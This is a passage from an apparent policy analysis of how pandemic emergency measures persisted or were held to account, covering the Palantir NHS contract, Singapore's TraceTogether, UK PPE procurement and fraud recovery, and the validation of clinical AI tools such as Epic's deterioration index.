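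NHS England also tried to limit its dependence on Palantir. It committed to only three years at first, with options to extend. It owns the data model it commissioned, can export its data at any time and has trained its own engineers. But Palantir keeps the rights to its Foundry software, so a new supplier would have to rebuild whatever relies on it.

The first real test of these protections came in 2026. In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to leave the contract at the three-year point, in March 2027, and argued that lock-in was not inevitable (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The government was already reviewing the contract (BNN Bloomberg, *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause*, 2026). The NHS had until December to tell the supplier if it was leaving, according to Powell's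 briefing for MPs, *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026).

On 16 November James Frith, a health minister, announced that the contract would run until March 2029. He called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The tender for a successor will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months.

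The review had reportedly concluded that replacing Palantir within four months was impractical. That is surely true, but the review came too late for the option to leave to be of much use. With an 18-month tender, the NHS would have had to start by September 2025 to have a new supplier ready at the break point.

Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, published by Foxglove, objects that the contract already requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If ministers had ended it in March 2027, the NHS could still have had Palantir's help until March 2029, when the extension runs out. But ending the contract would have committed ministers to leaving, whereas after an extension they still have to carry out their promise to leave.

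Campaigners disagree about what the decision means. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrates a government climbdown. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), written for Foxglove a day after the announcement, Hegarty welcomes the plan for a new tender but thinks lock-in has probably already happened. Frith spoke of avoiding "over-dependence" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

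The new timetable is tight. A tender that starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months would finish in January 2029, leaving about two months to move the service. One that starts in December would finish after the contract expired. The original contract allows two further one-year extensions, to March 2031. Ministers may well keep to 2029, but a delay of a few months would put their successors in much the same position as ministers were in 2026.

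Some parts of the NHS also depend on the platform more than others. Good Law Project reports that 29 hospital trusts listed as benefiting from the platform had never used it, and those trusts could presumably leave without much trouble. Leaving will be harder for NHS England's national teams and for hospitals that have built their scheduling around the software.

Staying with the supplier has had a drawback besides the price. In September 2026 Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of sharing their data, with about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). A health planning platform becomes less useful as people withdraw from it. Some of the mistrust concerns the company's politics and its other customers, so a fully competitive contract in 2020 might not have prevented it.

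### A new purpose for old data

An emergency measure can also grow without anyone renewing it. Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app, and later a small token, recorded which devices had been nearby so that officials could trace an infected person's contacts. Ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a home affairs minister, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. More than three-quarters of residents had joined by then. The police needed no new law, because the criminal procedure code already let them demand any data relevant to a case. They had used this power to obtain the data once, in a murder investigation. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the assurance, admitted that he had not thought of the code at the time.

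After a public outcry, Singapore's Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for records connected with one murder case.

This was a broken assurance, but hardly a lasting expansion of police powers. The system ended, and the new law left the police with less access than they had in January. A sunset clause would not have prevented the problem, because the change came while the emergency measure was still in force. Before people started carrying the tokens, Singapore needed a legal limit on who could use the data.

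### Codification

Some exceptions last because legislators decide to keep them. The Coronavirus Act allowed English and Welsh courts to hold far more hearings by video. Ministers extended these provisions for a few months in 2022 while Parliament put permanent rules in the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act. This resembles the pattern Higgs described, because the emergency had made remote hearings seem normal. But the courts also had two years of experience with them by then, and Parliament debated the permanent version before passing it. Legislating after experience and debate is a much better way to keep an exception than renewing it repeatedly, whether or not remote hearings are a good idea.

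The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025, did something similar for emergency purchasing. It keeps the old exception for extreme urgency, and Section 42 adds a power for ministers to make regulations permitting direct awards for specified contracts when they consider this necessary to protect life, health or public safety. In another pandemic, a minister could make one regulation allowing buyers to purchase gowns without competition, so hundreds of officials would not have to justify doing so for each contract.

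The regulations would save time and make the decision easier to find and challenge, but they could also last too long. The Act requires ministers to keep them under review and revoke them when they are no longer necessary, but it sets no expiry date. Experience with the Coronavirus Act suggests that setting one would have been safer.

The new publication duties are a clearer improvement. The UK government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, explains that buyers must now publish a transparency notice before making a direct award. Most direct awards then face a standstill of eight working days, in which rivals can object, although urgent awards and those made to protect life are exempt. Overworked buyers could still fail to publish, as many did in 2020, but the rules no longer let them leave the notice until after the purchase.

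The duty to publish a transparency notice applies to direct awards under the Act's special grounds, but not to orders placed through a framework. If the NHS bought Foundry for the Data Store today the way it did in December 2020, it would not have to publish a notice first.

It is too early to tell how the Act will perform in an emergency, but buyers still often skip competition in ordinary times. Open Contracting Partnership's *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026), from a non-profit that promotes open purchasing data, found that 41% of procedures in the first year were direct awards. Most of these were small purchases below the value at which the full rules apply. Direct awards of larger contracts made up about 7% of all procedures, which is not comparable with the matching 2019 estimate because the new figure's denominator includes a great many small purchases. Direct awards fell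 from 53% of procedures in March 2025 to 34% in February 2026.

Outsiders can at least see more than they could under the old rules. The Open Contracting Partnership can now calculate 57 of its 71 indicators of how well the market is working, up from 35.

### Routine use

An exception can also become routine without any change to its wording if people use it so often that the normal rule hardly applies. The best evidence comes from hospitals, whose break-glass systems log each use.

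*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), by Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, analysed a month of logs from a records system in Central Norway. Staff could normally open only the records that their role and department gave them access to. To open any other record, they had to choose a reason from a list or type their own.

In that month, 43% of the 12,258 users invoked the exception to open the records of 54% of the 99,352 patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this use was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional.

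Staff probably had legitimate reasons for most of the access in the logs. Patients move between departments, and a nurse may need a record before the computer system shows the move. This suggests that the normal rule was too narrow for the way the hospitals worked.

This harmed later review. Spending even one minute on each affected patient would have taken about 900 hours, a month's work for five or six full-time auditors. Many of the recorded reasons were also standard phrases or too vague to check, so a snooper's entry would have looked like everyone else's. The more informative entries still showed which kinds of access the hospitals should have allowed in the first place, and Røstad and Edsberg proposed using the logs to identify these and reduce the need for the exception.

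The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic records "during an emergency". A separate provision requires them to record and examine activity in their systems. Neither provision sets a rate of emergency access at which a hospital must reconsider its normal access rules.

Purchasing data contain a similar warning sign. The Open Contracting Partnership found that, among large English councils, small purchases without competition made up 95% of Bristol's tenders but less than 30% of Leeds's. These purchases are lawful and have nothing to do with emergencies. But two big cities are unlikely to differ that much in what they need to buy, so habit probably explains most of the gap.

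## Who was held to account after the pandemic

Reviewing emergency purchases afterwards protects the public only if the review has consequences. Britain has held many reviews of its pandemic purchasing since 2020. The results vary across five kinds of accountability: public disclosure of what happened, court rulings on whether it was lawful, recovery of money, punishment of the people responsible, and reform of how officials will act next time.

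| Kind of accountability | Best result in the UK | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Auditors described the High Priority Lane within eight months | The public inquiry reported after six years |
| Legal judgment | The High Court twice found that the government had acted unlawfully | Neither ruling undid a contract |
| Recovery | The health department cancelled £0.7 billion of surplus orders | It gave up claims worth £762 million |
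| Punishment | Courts jailed or disqualified people who abused other pandemic schemes and markets | The Serious Fraud Office prosecuted nobody after 195 referrals |
| Reform | Parliament doubled the time limit for suing over Covid-19 fraud | Ministers have yet to answer the Inquiry's report on purchasing |

### Disclosure

The National Audit Office published the first full account of the High Priority Lane in November 2020, explaining how it worked and how many of its suppliers had won contracts. Hallett had legal powers to demand evidence and almost six more years, but her figures on the lane's advantage were similar. The early audit was good enough for most purposes, including deciding never to build such a lane again.

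In November 2021, the health department published a list of the lane's suppliers, which the auditors had not done. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, had ordered the department to release the names.

Nigel Boardman, a lawyer, completed the official review of pandemic purchasing in May 2021. He could question officials while their memories were fresh. But he was a non-executive director of the business department, and campaigners doubted that he was independent enough to judge the government.

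Campaigners' lawsuits revealed details that the official reviews had left out. Most of the emails showing how referrals for PestFix and Ayanda worked are public because Good Law Project sued and the judge quoted them. But litigation informs the public only about contracts that somebody can afford to challenge.

The Inquiry was the most thorough of these efforts and the slowest. By law it cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, so other bodies have to act on what it finds. In England a buyer normally has six years to sue over a broken contract. Hallett reported in July 2026, after that time had run out for some of the earliest purchases.

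### What the courts decided

In February 2021 Mr Justice Chamberlain issued a declaration as the remedy for the late contract notices, formally stating what the law required and how the health department had breached it. A further court order in March recorded that the department had published 608 of 708 relevant contracts, leaving 100 unpublished. Less than two weeks earlier, Boris Johnson had told MPs that the contracts were on the record for everybody to see.

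In the High Priority Lane ruling of 12 January 2022, O'Farrell held that the department had breached its duty to treat suppliers equally when it gave PestFix and Ayanda priority because of who had referred them. She rejected the argument that its checks on the companies and their goods were so poor as to be unlawful. She thought both companies would very probably have won contracts anyway, because they offered large quantities of equipment that the NHS urgently needed. She therefore did not grant even a declaration, and left the breach recorded only in the judgment.

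A stronger remedy would probably not have helped by then. The department had paid for the goods and taken delivery, and cancelling the contracts would have punished suppliers for the way officials had sorted their offers. A court could have done more in April 2020 by ordering officials to stop using the lane. But rival suppliers did not know the lane existed, and they could not see who was winning contracts because the department published its notices late.

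Officials in another emergency can still use the ruling as guidance. They may prioritise an offer because of its size or urgency, but not because a minister passed it on.

### Recovering the money

Reports on pandemic losses give several large totals, which measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Almost £10 billion | Waste on protective equipment, including stock nobody needed |
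| £10.9 billion | Estimated fraud and error across all UK Covid-19 spending, including loans, grants and wage support |
| £1.4 billion | The cost of failed contracts for protective equipment |
| £256 million | The health department's estimate of its losses to fraud on protective equipment |

The first two totals are similar by coincidence. The £10.9 billion excludes surplus equipment because the government had meant to buy it, as Mark Cheeseman, head of the Public Sector Fraud Authority, explained in the Public Accounts Committee's *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner* (2026). The £1.4 billion comes from a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Covid Counter-Fraud Commissioner* (2025).

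By December 2024 the health department's anti-fraud unit had recovered about £63 million of an estimated £256 million in fraud, or 25%, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition cites a higher estimate, £324 million, which would lower the share recovered to 19%.

The department saved about 11 times as much money by cancelling orders early as the anti-fraud unit recovered. In August 2020 the department realised how much it had over-ordered and began cancelling contracts, which eventually totalled £0.7 billion, according to HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025). Most of those suppliers had presumably done nothing wrong, so the savings were not money recovered from fraudsters.

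That Treasury publication is the final report of Tom Hayhoe, a former retailer and NHS trust chair whom the government appointed as Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner in December 2024. When Hayhoe started, the health department was in dispute over 55 contracts for protective equipment worth £1,258 million. A year later, eight contracts worth £325 million were still in dispute, and by June 2026 five were.

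Most of the £933 million reduction in the first year probably came from the department dropping claims. Hayhoe endorsed its proposals not to pursue claims worth £762 million, about four-fifths of the reduction if all of those claims were among the original 55 disputes, as seems likely.

He had reasons for accepting the loss. He told the Public Accounts Committee that some contracts were defective or had corrupted files attached because officials had sent them out too hastily. Some suppliers were in China, and there was no prospect of making them pay. Leading City law firms advised that the chances of winning were too low to justify spending more.

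The department's over-ordering also weakened its case. A buyer who sues for damages has to prove a loss, and at one point the department held at least 104 months' supply of clinical gowns. A supplier of faulty gowns could argue that they would have expired before anyone wore them, so the faults had caused the department no loss.

Inspecting the gowns late did further damage. According to a government press release reproduced in UKPOL's *Government Releases Cost of Failed Covid Contracts*, 52% of the gowns failed to meet safety standards, and the warranties had expired by the time anyone tested them.

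Hayhoe told the committee that the High Priority Lane did not lead to greater financial losses in the end, because the department got its money back from the lane's failed contracts. That may be true of most of them, but PPE Medpro, which came through the lane, has repaid nothing.

### PPE Medpro

The UK government has taken only one supplier to court over protective equipment, according to the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition. That supplier, PPE Medpro, agreed in mid-2020 to sell the health department 25 million sterile surgical gowns for £122 million. Baroness Mone, then a Conservative peer, had recommended the company to the government.

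The contract allowed no more than about one gown in a million to be non-sterile. Testing finished gowns can't realistically prove this, because a laboratory would have to test about three million and find none contaminated to be 95% confident. Manufacturers therefore rely on a validated process. They measure the microbes on sample gowns, use the result to set a radiation dose, and test whether the dose works.

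PPE Medpro never produced evidence that anyone had set the dose this way, according to the High Court's summary of its judgment, *Department of Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro Limited* (2025). The gowns' CE marks also lacked the number of an independent assessment body, which sterile devices need. The company argued that officials had accepted its documents before signing. The judge found that the officials had made no clear promise to treat those documents as proof, and that the company had presented no evidence that it relied on such a promise.

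The department had also made mistakes. It had an agent in China who could have inspected the gowns before they left, but nobody inspected them until some time after they reached Britain. The department rejected them just before Christmas 2020, which the court considered too late. The department still recovered the full price as damages, because it could not use the gowns as sterile ones and had no reasonable market for them as anything else.

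The department also claimed £8.6 million for storing the gowns, but it lost that claim because its records were poor, even though the supplier had clearly broken its contract. Its evidence was a spreadsheet with few supporting documents, presented by a witness who did not know how it had been compiled.

The judge ordered PPE Medpro to pay by 15 October 2025 (Smith, *Firm linked to Michelle Mone must pay back £122m to government*, BBC). The company had started insolvency proceedings the day before the ruling. With interest, it owed about £148 million. It held less than £1 million and also faced a £39 million tax claim (Jones, 2026, *Mone and Barrowman sued personally as liquidators chase PPE Medpro millions*). Even if the department received all of that money, it would get back less than a penny for every pound it was owed. A year after the deadline, the department had received nothing (Mahmood,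 2026, *It's been a year since Tory peer Michelle Mone-linked PPE firm missed*).

Any substantial repayment will probably have to come from someone other than PPE Medpro. The company's liquidators are suing six people and five companies connected with it, including Mone, her husband Doug Barrowman and four former directors. In 2023, Barrowman confirmed that he was the company's ultimate owner, and Mone confirmed that she was a beneficiary of a trust that received some of the company's profits. Neither was ever a director, and both have denied wrongdoing. No court has yet decided the liquidators' claims.

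The 2025 judgment established a breach of contract but did not establish fraud. Barrowman's spokesperson called the judgment a "travesty of justice", according to NotLtd's *PPE Medpro ordered to repay £122m in DHSC gown dispute* (2025). The National Crime Agency's criminal investigation was still under way in June 2026, so Hallett's chapter on the company remains unpublished.

### Punishment

The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the most complex frauds in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, received 195 referrals about protective equipment and test kits but has not prosecuted any of them. The Crown Prosecution Service told the Inquiry that the only investigation into pandemic purchasing of protective equipment in England and Wales was into PPE Medpro. Police in Scotland and London reported no criminal investigations into the purchasing, and prosecutors in Northern Ireland had no record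 of a case.

A referral is only an allegation, and nobody has published how many of the 195 were strong. Some people have gone to court over pandemic supplies. The National Crime Agency's *'Show me the money!' Fraudsters sentenced after spending PPE supply money* describes three people who promised to supply gloves and spent the money on luxury cars and a house renovation. In one deal, for 12 million boxes, the buyer's payment was supposed to stay in a holding account until the deal was complete, but they and their associates took it out as soon as it arrived.

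Another case concerned a laboratory that sold Covid-19 tests to travellers and the public. The company skipped tests that customers had paid for and issued false results. Over two months in 2021 it reported 45 positives from 138,738 tests. Inspectors visited in July 2021, and on 4 December 2026 a court sentenced the owner, a former councillor, to three years and ten months in prison (MHRA, 2026). Even this successful case took more than five years from inspection to sentencing.

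The UK has punished many more people for abusing emergency business loans. By March 2026 the Insolvency Service had disqualified 2,940 company directors over Covid-19 loans and secured criminal outcomes against 86 people, according to the *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026). The service received no referrals about the purchase of healthcare equipment.

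Loan fraud is probably easier to prove than procurement fraud. An investigator can compare the turnover on a loan application with the company's tax return. A shipment of bad masks may result from fraud, incompetence or a dishonest factory further up the supply chain, and where officials relaxed the paperwork requirements, missing certificates prove little. Disqualification also requires only the civil standard of proof and can last 15 years. Hayhoe thinks the government pays too much attention to criminal cases, which are expensive, often fail and recover very little.

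Neither of these routes is aimed at ministers or officials. Hayhoe's brief covered fraud but not corruption or cronyism, although Labour had promised a commissioner for corruption. Transparency International complained to the Public Accounts Committee that this left the wider risks unexamined. Hayhoe replied that Baroness Hodge had a separate anti-corruption role, and that he could not have handled both subjects in a year. He added that there appeared to have been some cronyism, but that it did not necessarily lead to fraud.

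Fulop (2026), a board member of Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice, writes in *The PPE scandal has been exposed. Now we need accountability* that accountability has been "almost entirely absent". This is fair as a description of punishment, but not of disclosure. However, there is a good argument against punishing officials for honest mistakes in March 2020, because their successors would learn to wait for complete paperwork while hospitals ran out of gowns. Hayhoe criticised many of the officials' decisions and still paid tribute to their integrity.

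This defence is much weaker for failures that continued after supplies had stabilised, such as leaving gowns uninspected until the warranty ran out. But it is hard to say who was responsible for the uninspected gowns, because several organisations shared the work of inspection.

### The United States and South Africa

In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion. The same law created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee to oversee the spending and gave it $80 million. The committee brings together inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from within.

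The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee has contributed mainly by matching data. In January 2023 it reported that applicants had used 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in pandemic loans. The numbers either did not exist or did not match the applicant's name and date of birth. Officials could have run the same comparison before paying out the loans, but they did not.

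In August 2022 Congress extended the deadline for prosecuting fraud in the two main pandemic business loan programs from five years to ten. By April 2024 the Justice Department had charged more than 3,500 people with pandemic fraud of all kinds.

America's record on recovering the money was less impressive. In 2023 the inspector general for the Small Business Administration, which ran the loans, estimated that more than $200 billion had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants. Lenders, borrowers and investigators had returned or seized nearly $30 billion, or about 15%. The agency put the fraud at only $36 billion. The UK has recovered about 17% of its £10.9 billion, but that total includes honest errors, so the two rates are not directly comparable. America's clearest advantage is the number of people it has prosecuted, but most of those cases concern loans and benefits, so they are weak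 evidence of how well it would have handled purchases of faulty gowns.

South Africa is a closer comparison for purchasing. In 2020 its Auditor-General audited relief spending while departments were still making the payments. The first report, published that September, found that some departments had paid up to five times the recommended price for protective equipment. Buyers could still correct their prices at that point, but a later inquiry would have come too late for that.

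In July 2020 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, authorised the Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption body, to examine pandemic contracts across government. The unit can ask a dedicated civil court, the Special Tribunal, to cancel contracts and freeze assets. Its final report, which the presidency released in January 2022, covered 5,467 contracts worth R14.3 billion. The unit had finished examining 4,549 of them and judged 2,803 of those, or 62%, to be irregular. It referred 224 officials for discipline and sent 386 matters to prosecutors.

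By then the unit had recovered only R34 million in cash and assets, about 0.2% of the value of the contracts under investigation, although it hoped to recover about R550 million more. The political consequences were greater than in Britain. The health minister, Zweli Mkhize, resigned in August 2021 over a communications contract that the unit had investigated, but he denied wrongdoing.

### Why some efforts recovered more

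Investigators in all three countries needed records they could trust. The American committee could match Social Security numbers because every loan application contained one. In Britain, the tax authority, HMRC, recovered £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion the government got back. Hayhoe credits this largely to the data HMRC already held on companies and individuals, and to its practice of analysing them. The health department had no such advantage because it was dealing with new suppliers and scattered files.

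Early funding also mattered. The American committee had a budget before most of the frauds happened. The British commissioner arrived when many recovery efforts were winding down, and his appointment lasted a year. HMRC had closed its dedicated Covid-19 team in 2023 because it expected better returns from other work, even though the team was still bringing in much more than it cost.

The UK Treasury has adopted one of Hayhoe's remedies. Since April 2026, its guidance has encouraged departments planning a crisis programme to set aside an indicative "clean-up cost" for recovery and enforcement. Officials would then see what skipping a check could cost when they decide whether to skip it. But the step is optional, and a department short of money in an emergency may well leave it out.

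Requiring prompt inspection would have protected the government's right to reject goods, but a short time limit for going to court mostly protects the supplier. In December 2025 Parliament extended the limit for civil claims over Covid-19 fraud from six years to twelve. Some claims would otherwise have started to expire in March 2026. The extension does not appear to help against a supplier that delivered bad goods without committing fraud.

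Winning a case recovers little if the defendant has no money. The business department addressed this by objecting when companies with unpaid pandemic loans applied to dissolve themselves. Around 70,000 of them then repaid their loans or withdrew their applications, which Hayhoe estimates may have prevented £0.9 billion of fraud. The department could do this cheaply because the companies still existed. Collecting from a company like PPE Medpro is much harder after the money has left it.

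A buyer could reduce that risk by holding back part of the price until the goods pass inspection. In April 2020 many sellers would have refused and sold to another country. By the summer, when the UK had more stock than it could use, the department could have insisted.

### Reform and the government's response

Besides the new publication duties, the UK's Procurement Act created a unit to investigate alleged breaches of purchasing law. The law that extended the time limit also lets the Public Sector Fraud Authority search premises, demand information from third parties and impose civil penalties. In June 2026 the government expected to start using these powers that autumn.

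The government accepted most of Hayhoe's recommendations but weakened several that would have constrained decision-makers. He wanted every novel crisis decision to involve a "Challenge Champion", a person of equal rank whose job is to object. The government replied that its risk guidance already supports such challenge. He also proposed regular checks on ministerial directions that carry a fraud risk. In his summary, the directions would lapse unless ministers refreshed them after four months, but he formally recommended only an update every four months. The government adopted neither version, arguing that separate rules for fraud would complicate the system. It promised a letter to accounting officers and a review.

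Ministers have also delayed a reform that would make unfamiliar suppliers easier to check. Small companies will have to file profit and loss accounts from April 2028, a year later than planned. They can keep these accounts off the public register, though investigators will still see them. Hayhoe had argued that publishing turnover and profit deters fraud, and told MPs he was disappointed.

Under one accepted recommendation, a panel of ministers, officials and outsiders is to review progress every six months for two years. Hayhoe asked for the panel because governments often fail to act on the lessons of a crisis, and it may make the other recommendations more likely to be carried out. The Institute for Government (2026), a think tank, considers preventing fraud in the next emergency more important than trying to recover further losses from the last one. That seems right, given how little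 money can still be recovered.

By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have responded to Hallett's purchasing report. When the report was published in July, a spokesperson said the government would consider the recommendations carefully and respond "in due course" (Dunton, 2026, *Covid Inquiry*). The Inquiry asks for responses within six months, so ministers had until mid-January 2027.

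The government has responded to other parts of the Inquiry. In September it published its response on healthcare, the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), and in October it published one on vaccines. It also tracks its progress on a public dashboard, which it redesigned in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026) describes a separate tracker that bereaved families have launched to assess the government's response to every recommendation.

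## AI tools used in the pandemic and the limits of the comparison

Hospitals and researchers also used AI in 2020, and their experience is more direct evidence about AI in an emergency than purchases of masks and gowns. Most of the tools were small statistical or machine-learning models that tried to detect Covid-19 or predict who would become seriously ill. Their accuracy is weak evidence about today's far more capable systems. But hospitals had to decide whether to rely on software that nobody had properly tested, and they still face such decisions.

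### Hundreds of published models

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) carried out the most thorough check of the published models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they updated until July 2022. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66 models, all at high or unclear risk of bias, and they advised against using any of them. A high risk of bias means that flaws in a study have probably made its model look better than it is.

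The final update assessed 606 models, or new tests of existing ones, that predicted who would catch the disease or how patients would fare. It rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and only 29 (5%) at low risk. The most common fault was too little data. One early diagnostic model used data from 132 people, only 26 of whom had the disease.

Researchers often compare such models by their *C index*, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who later deteriorates than to one who does not. (For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the same as the AUROC.) Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In studies at low risk of bias, Wynants and colleagues found that new models scored 0.77 to 0.93 when their developers tested them, while models tested on other people's data scored 0.56 to 0.78. The two groups contain different models, but accuracy often drops when a model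 is used on new patients.

A few models performed adequately in well-run studies. In February 2021, one family, QCovid, helped the NHS add about 1.7 million people in England to its list of those at highest risk.

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans performed worse. Reviewers found 2,212 studies published by 3 October 2020, kept 415 after a first screening and judged only 62 good enough to examine in detail. They considered none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen of the 62 studies took their comparison scans from a set of scans of children aged one to five, so a model could score well just by telling adults from children.

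According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models built in the usual way owed most of their performance to shortcuts of this kind. Testing them on another hospital's scans might not expose the problem, because the same shortcut could work there too.

### The index that hospitals used

During the pandemic, many American hospitals used a tool they already had, the *deterioration index* from Epic, whose software holds their patient records. The index combines a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into one risk score, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it before the pandemic for hospital patients in general.

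Hospitals would normally have tested the index on hundreds of patients before changing how staff worked, according to KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*, a digest of press reports from April 2020. Instead, dozens of hospitals were using it on Covid-19 patients while many still struggled to find out whether it worked for these patients. The Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* describes how some hospitals also built their own models, for example to decide who should get a scarce test or whom to contact first about antibody treatment.

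Epic (2020) reported that by 18 May, 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 Covid-19 patients. Mark Pierce, a senior doctor at one of them, Parkview Health, said that in such times "you really do the best you can with the numbers you have". This is a fair defence of using the index alongside a doctor's own judgement. Epic cited a favourable study from six health systems and reported that in more than 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours before. It had not given that much warning in the other cases, which made up as much as 60% of the total.

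An independent test, *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), followed 392 Covid-19 admissions at the University of Michigan between March and May 2020, of whom 103 needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The model's C index was 0.79, and its predictions did not differ by race or sex. When the researchers set a high threshold for an alert, 74% of the flagged patients deteriorated, typically a day after the first alert. But the alerts caught only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated, so it would have been dangerous for staff to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

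Later studies broadly confirmed that result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests of Epic's tools and compared them with the company's own figures.

| Epic tool | C index reported by Epic | C index in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis model (life-threatening reactions to infection) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
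| Readmission model | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Epic's claim for the deterioration index was therefore about right on average, but its claims for the other three tools were too high. A hospital in April 2020 could not have known which of the company's figures to trust. Performance also varied widely between hospitals and groups of patients, with individual results for the deterioration index ranging from 0.63 to 0.85. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) found that in Minnesota the index performed acceptably on single readings but poorly over a whole hospital stay, and that it did worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

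More awkwardly for the hospitals, a simpler tool did at least as well as Epic's index. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on almost 363,000 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out without a computer, had a C index of 0.83, against 0.81 for Epic's index. At a high-risk threshold, the simpler score gave a median warning of eight hours and Epic's gave one hour, though at a moderate threshold both gave 31 hours. The paper's listed affiliations include AgileMD, which sells the score that ranked first, so the comparison calls for some caution.

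Epic's index had not undergone a safety review before the pandemic, so the emergency did not remove one. More than 50 health systems were using the index by May 2020, and Edelson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had still not been formally vetted, although the FDA now regards such tools as medical devices. The emergency shortened the hospitals' own testing and led them to use the index for a new disease.

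### How the United States relaxed its rules on medical software

The FDA did suspend some reviews of other software. In April 2020 it let manufacturers modify previously cleared imaging devices without submitting the changes for review. The policy also covered image analysis software, according to Axis Imaging News' *FDA issues final guidance on enforcement policy for imaging systems during COVID-19*. A separate policy, the FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices Used to Support Patient Monitoring*, included software that helps clinicians make decisions about Covid-19 patients. The agency announced that it would not object to certain breaches of the law during the public health emergency, but it did not change the law itself.

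On 15 January 2021, five days before the Trump administration left office, the health department (HHS) proposed going much further. Its *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* proposed permanently exempting 84 types of device from premarket notification, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*, the 84 types included AI software, such as programs that check lung scans for signs of disease. Radiologists' professional bodies objected.

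The new administration withdrew the plan three months later. The FDA's withdrawal notice, *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), found no evidence that the department had consulted the FDA. The department had relied entirely on counts of reported harm, and for 50 types of device it had looked only at deaths. One catheter product had no reported deaths but 52 reports of injuries and 13 of malfunctions.

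Counting reports is an especially poor way to judge diagnostic software. The notice points out that an inaccurate reading can lead to a wrong clinical decision without appearing in the database. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may never find out, or may attribute the error to a difficult scan. There may also be few reports because few people use the product.

The temporary policies were set to last as long as the declared emergency, which officials kept renewing until 11 May 2023. FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) then kept the imaging policy and others in force for another 180 days, until early November, so that hospitals would not suddenly lose equipment. The emergency imaging policy therefore ran for about three and a half years before a planned return to the normal rules. By contrast, MedTech Dive reports that the FDA removed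 the expiry date from a different pandemic policy, on manufacturing changes, because shortages had continued.

### Where the comparison with masks holds

Hospitals knew less about Epic's index than Epic did, much as British buyers knew less about masks than the sellers did. The index is proprietary, and Epic's accuracy figures came from a few hospitals. The hospitals were worse off in one respect, because a laboratory can measure how well a mask filters, but a hospital can't check a prediction until it sees what happens to the patient.

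People who could judge the products were also scarce in both cases. The review by Wynants and colleagues required two reviewers for each study. Its final version covered papers published up to February 2021 but wasn't ready until 17 months later, so its findings came too late for the hospitals that had needed them most. More reviewers would have helped, and a better method can too. The University of Michigan's *Open-source patient model tops industry standard* (2022) describes a deterioration model that researchers tested at 12 other medical centres without asking them to share patient data. The university reports that the model beat Epic's index by more than 21% on accuracy.

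There is less evidence that senior people pushed hospitals into using AI, because researchers evaluated the index's predictions and not how managers decided to adopt it. Convenience may have mattered more, since the index came with software that hospitals already had.

The need was urgent in both cases, but skipping a check was easier to justify for masks than for Epic's index. A nurse without a proper mask might have had nothing better than a home-made one, while a nurse without the index still had clinical judgement and a simple score that probably worked about as well. The case for deploying any AI system in a hurry likewise depends partly on how good the existing method is.

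### Where the comparison breaks down

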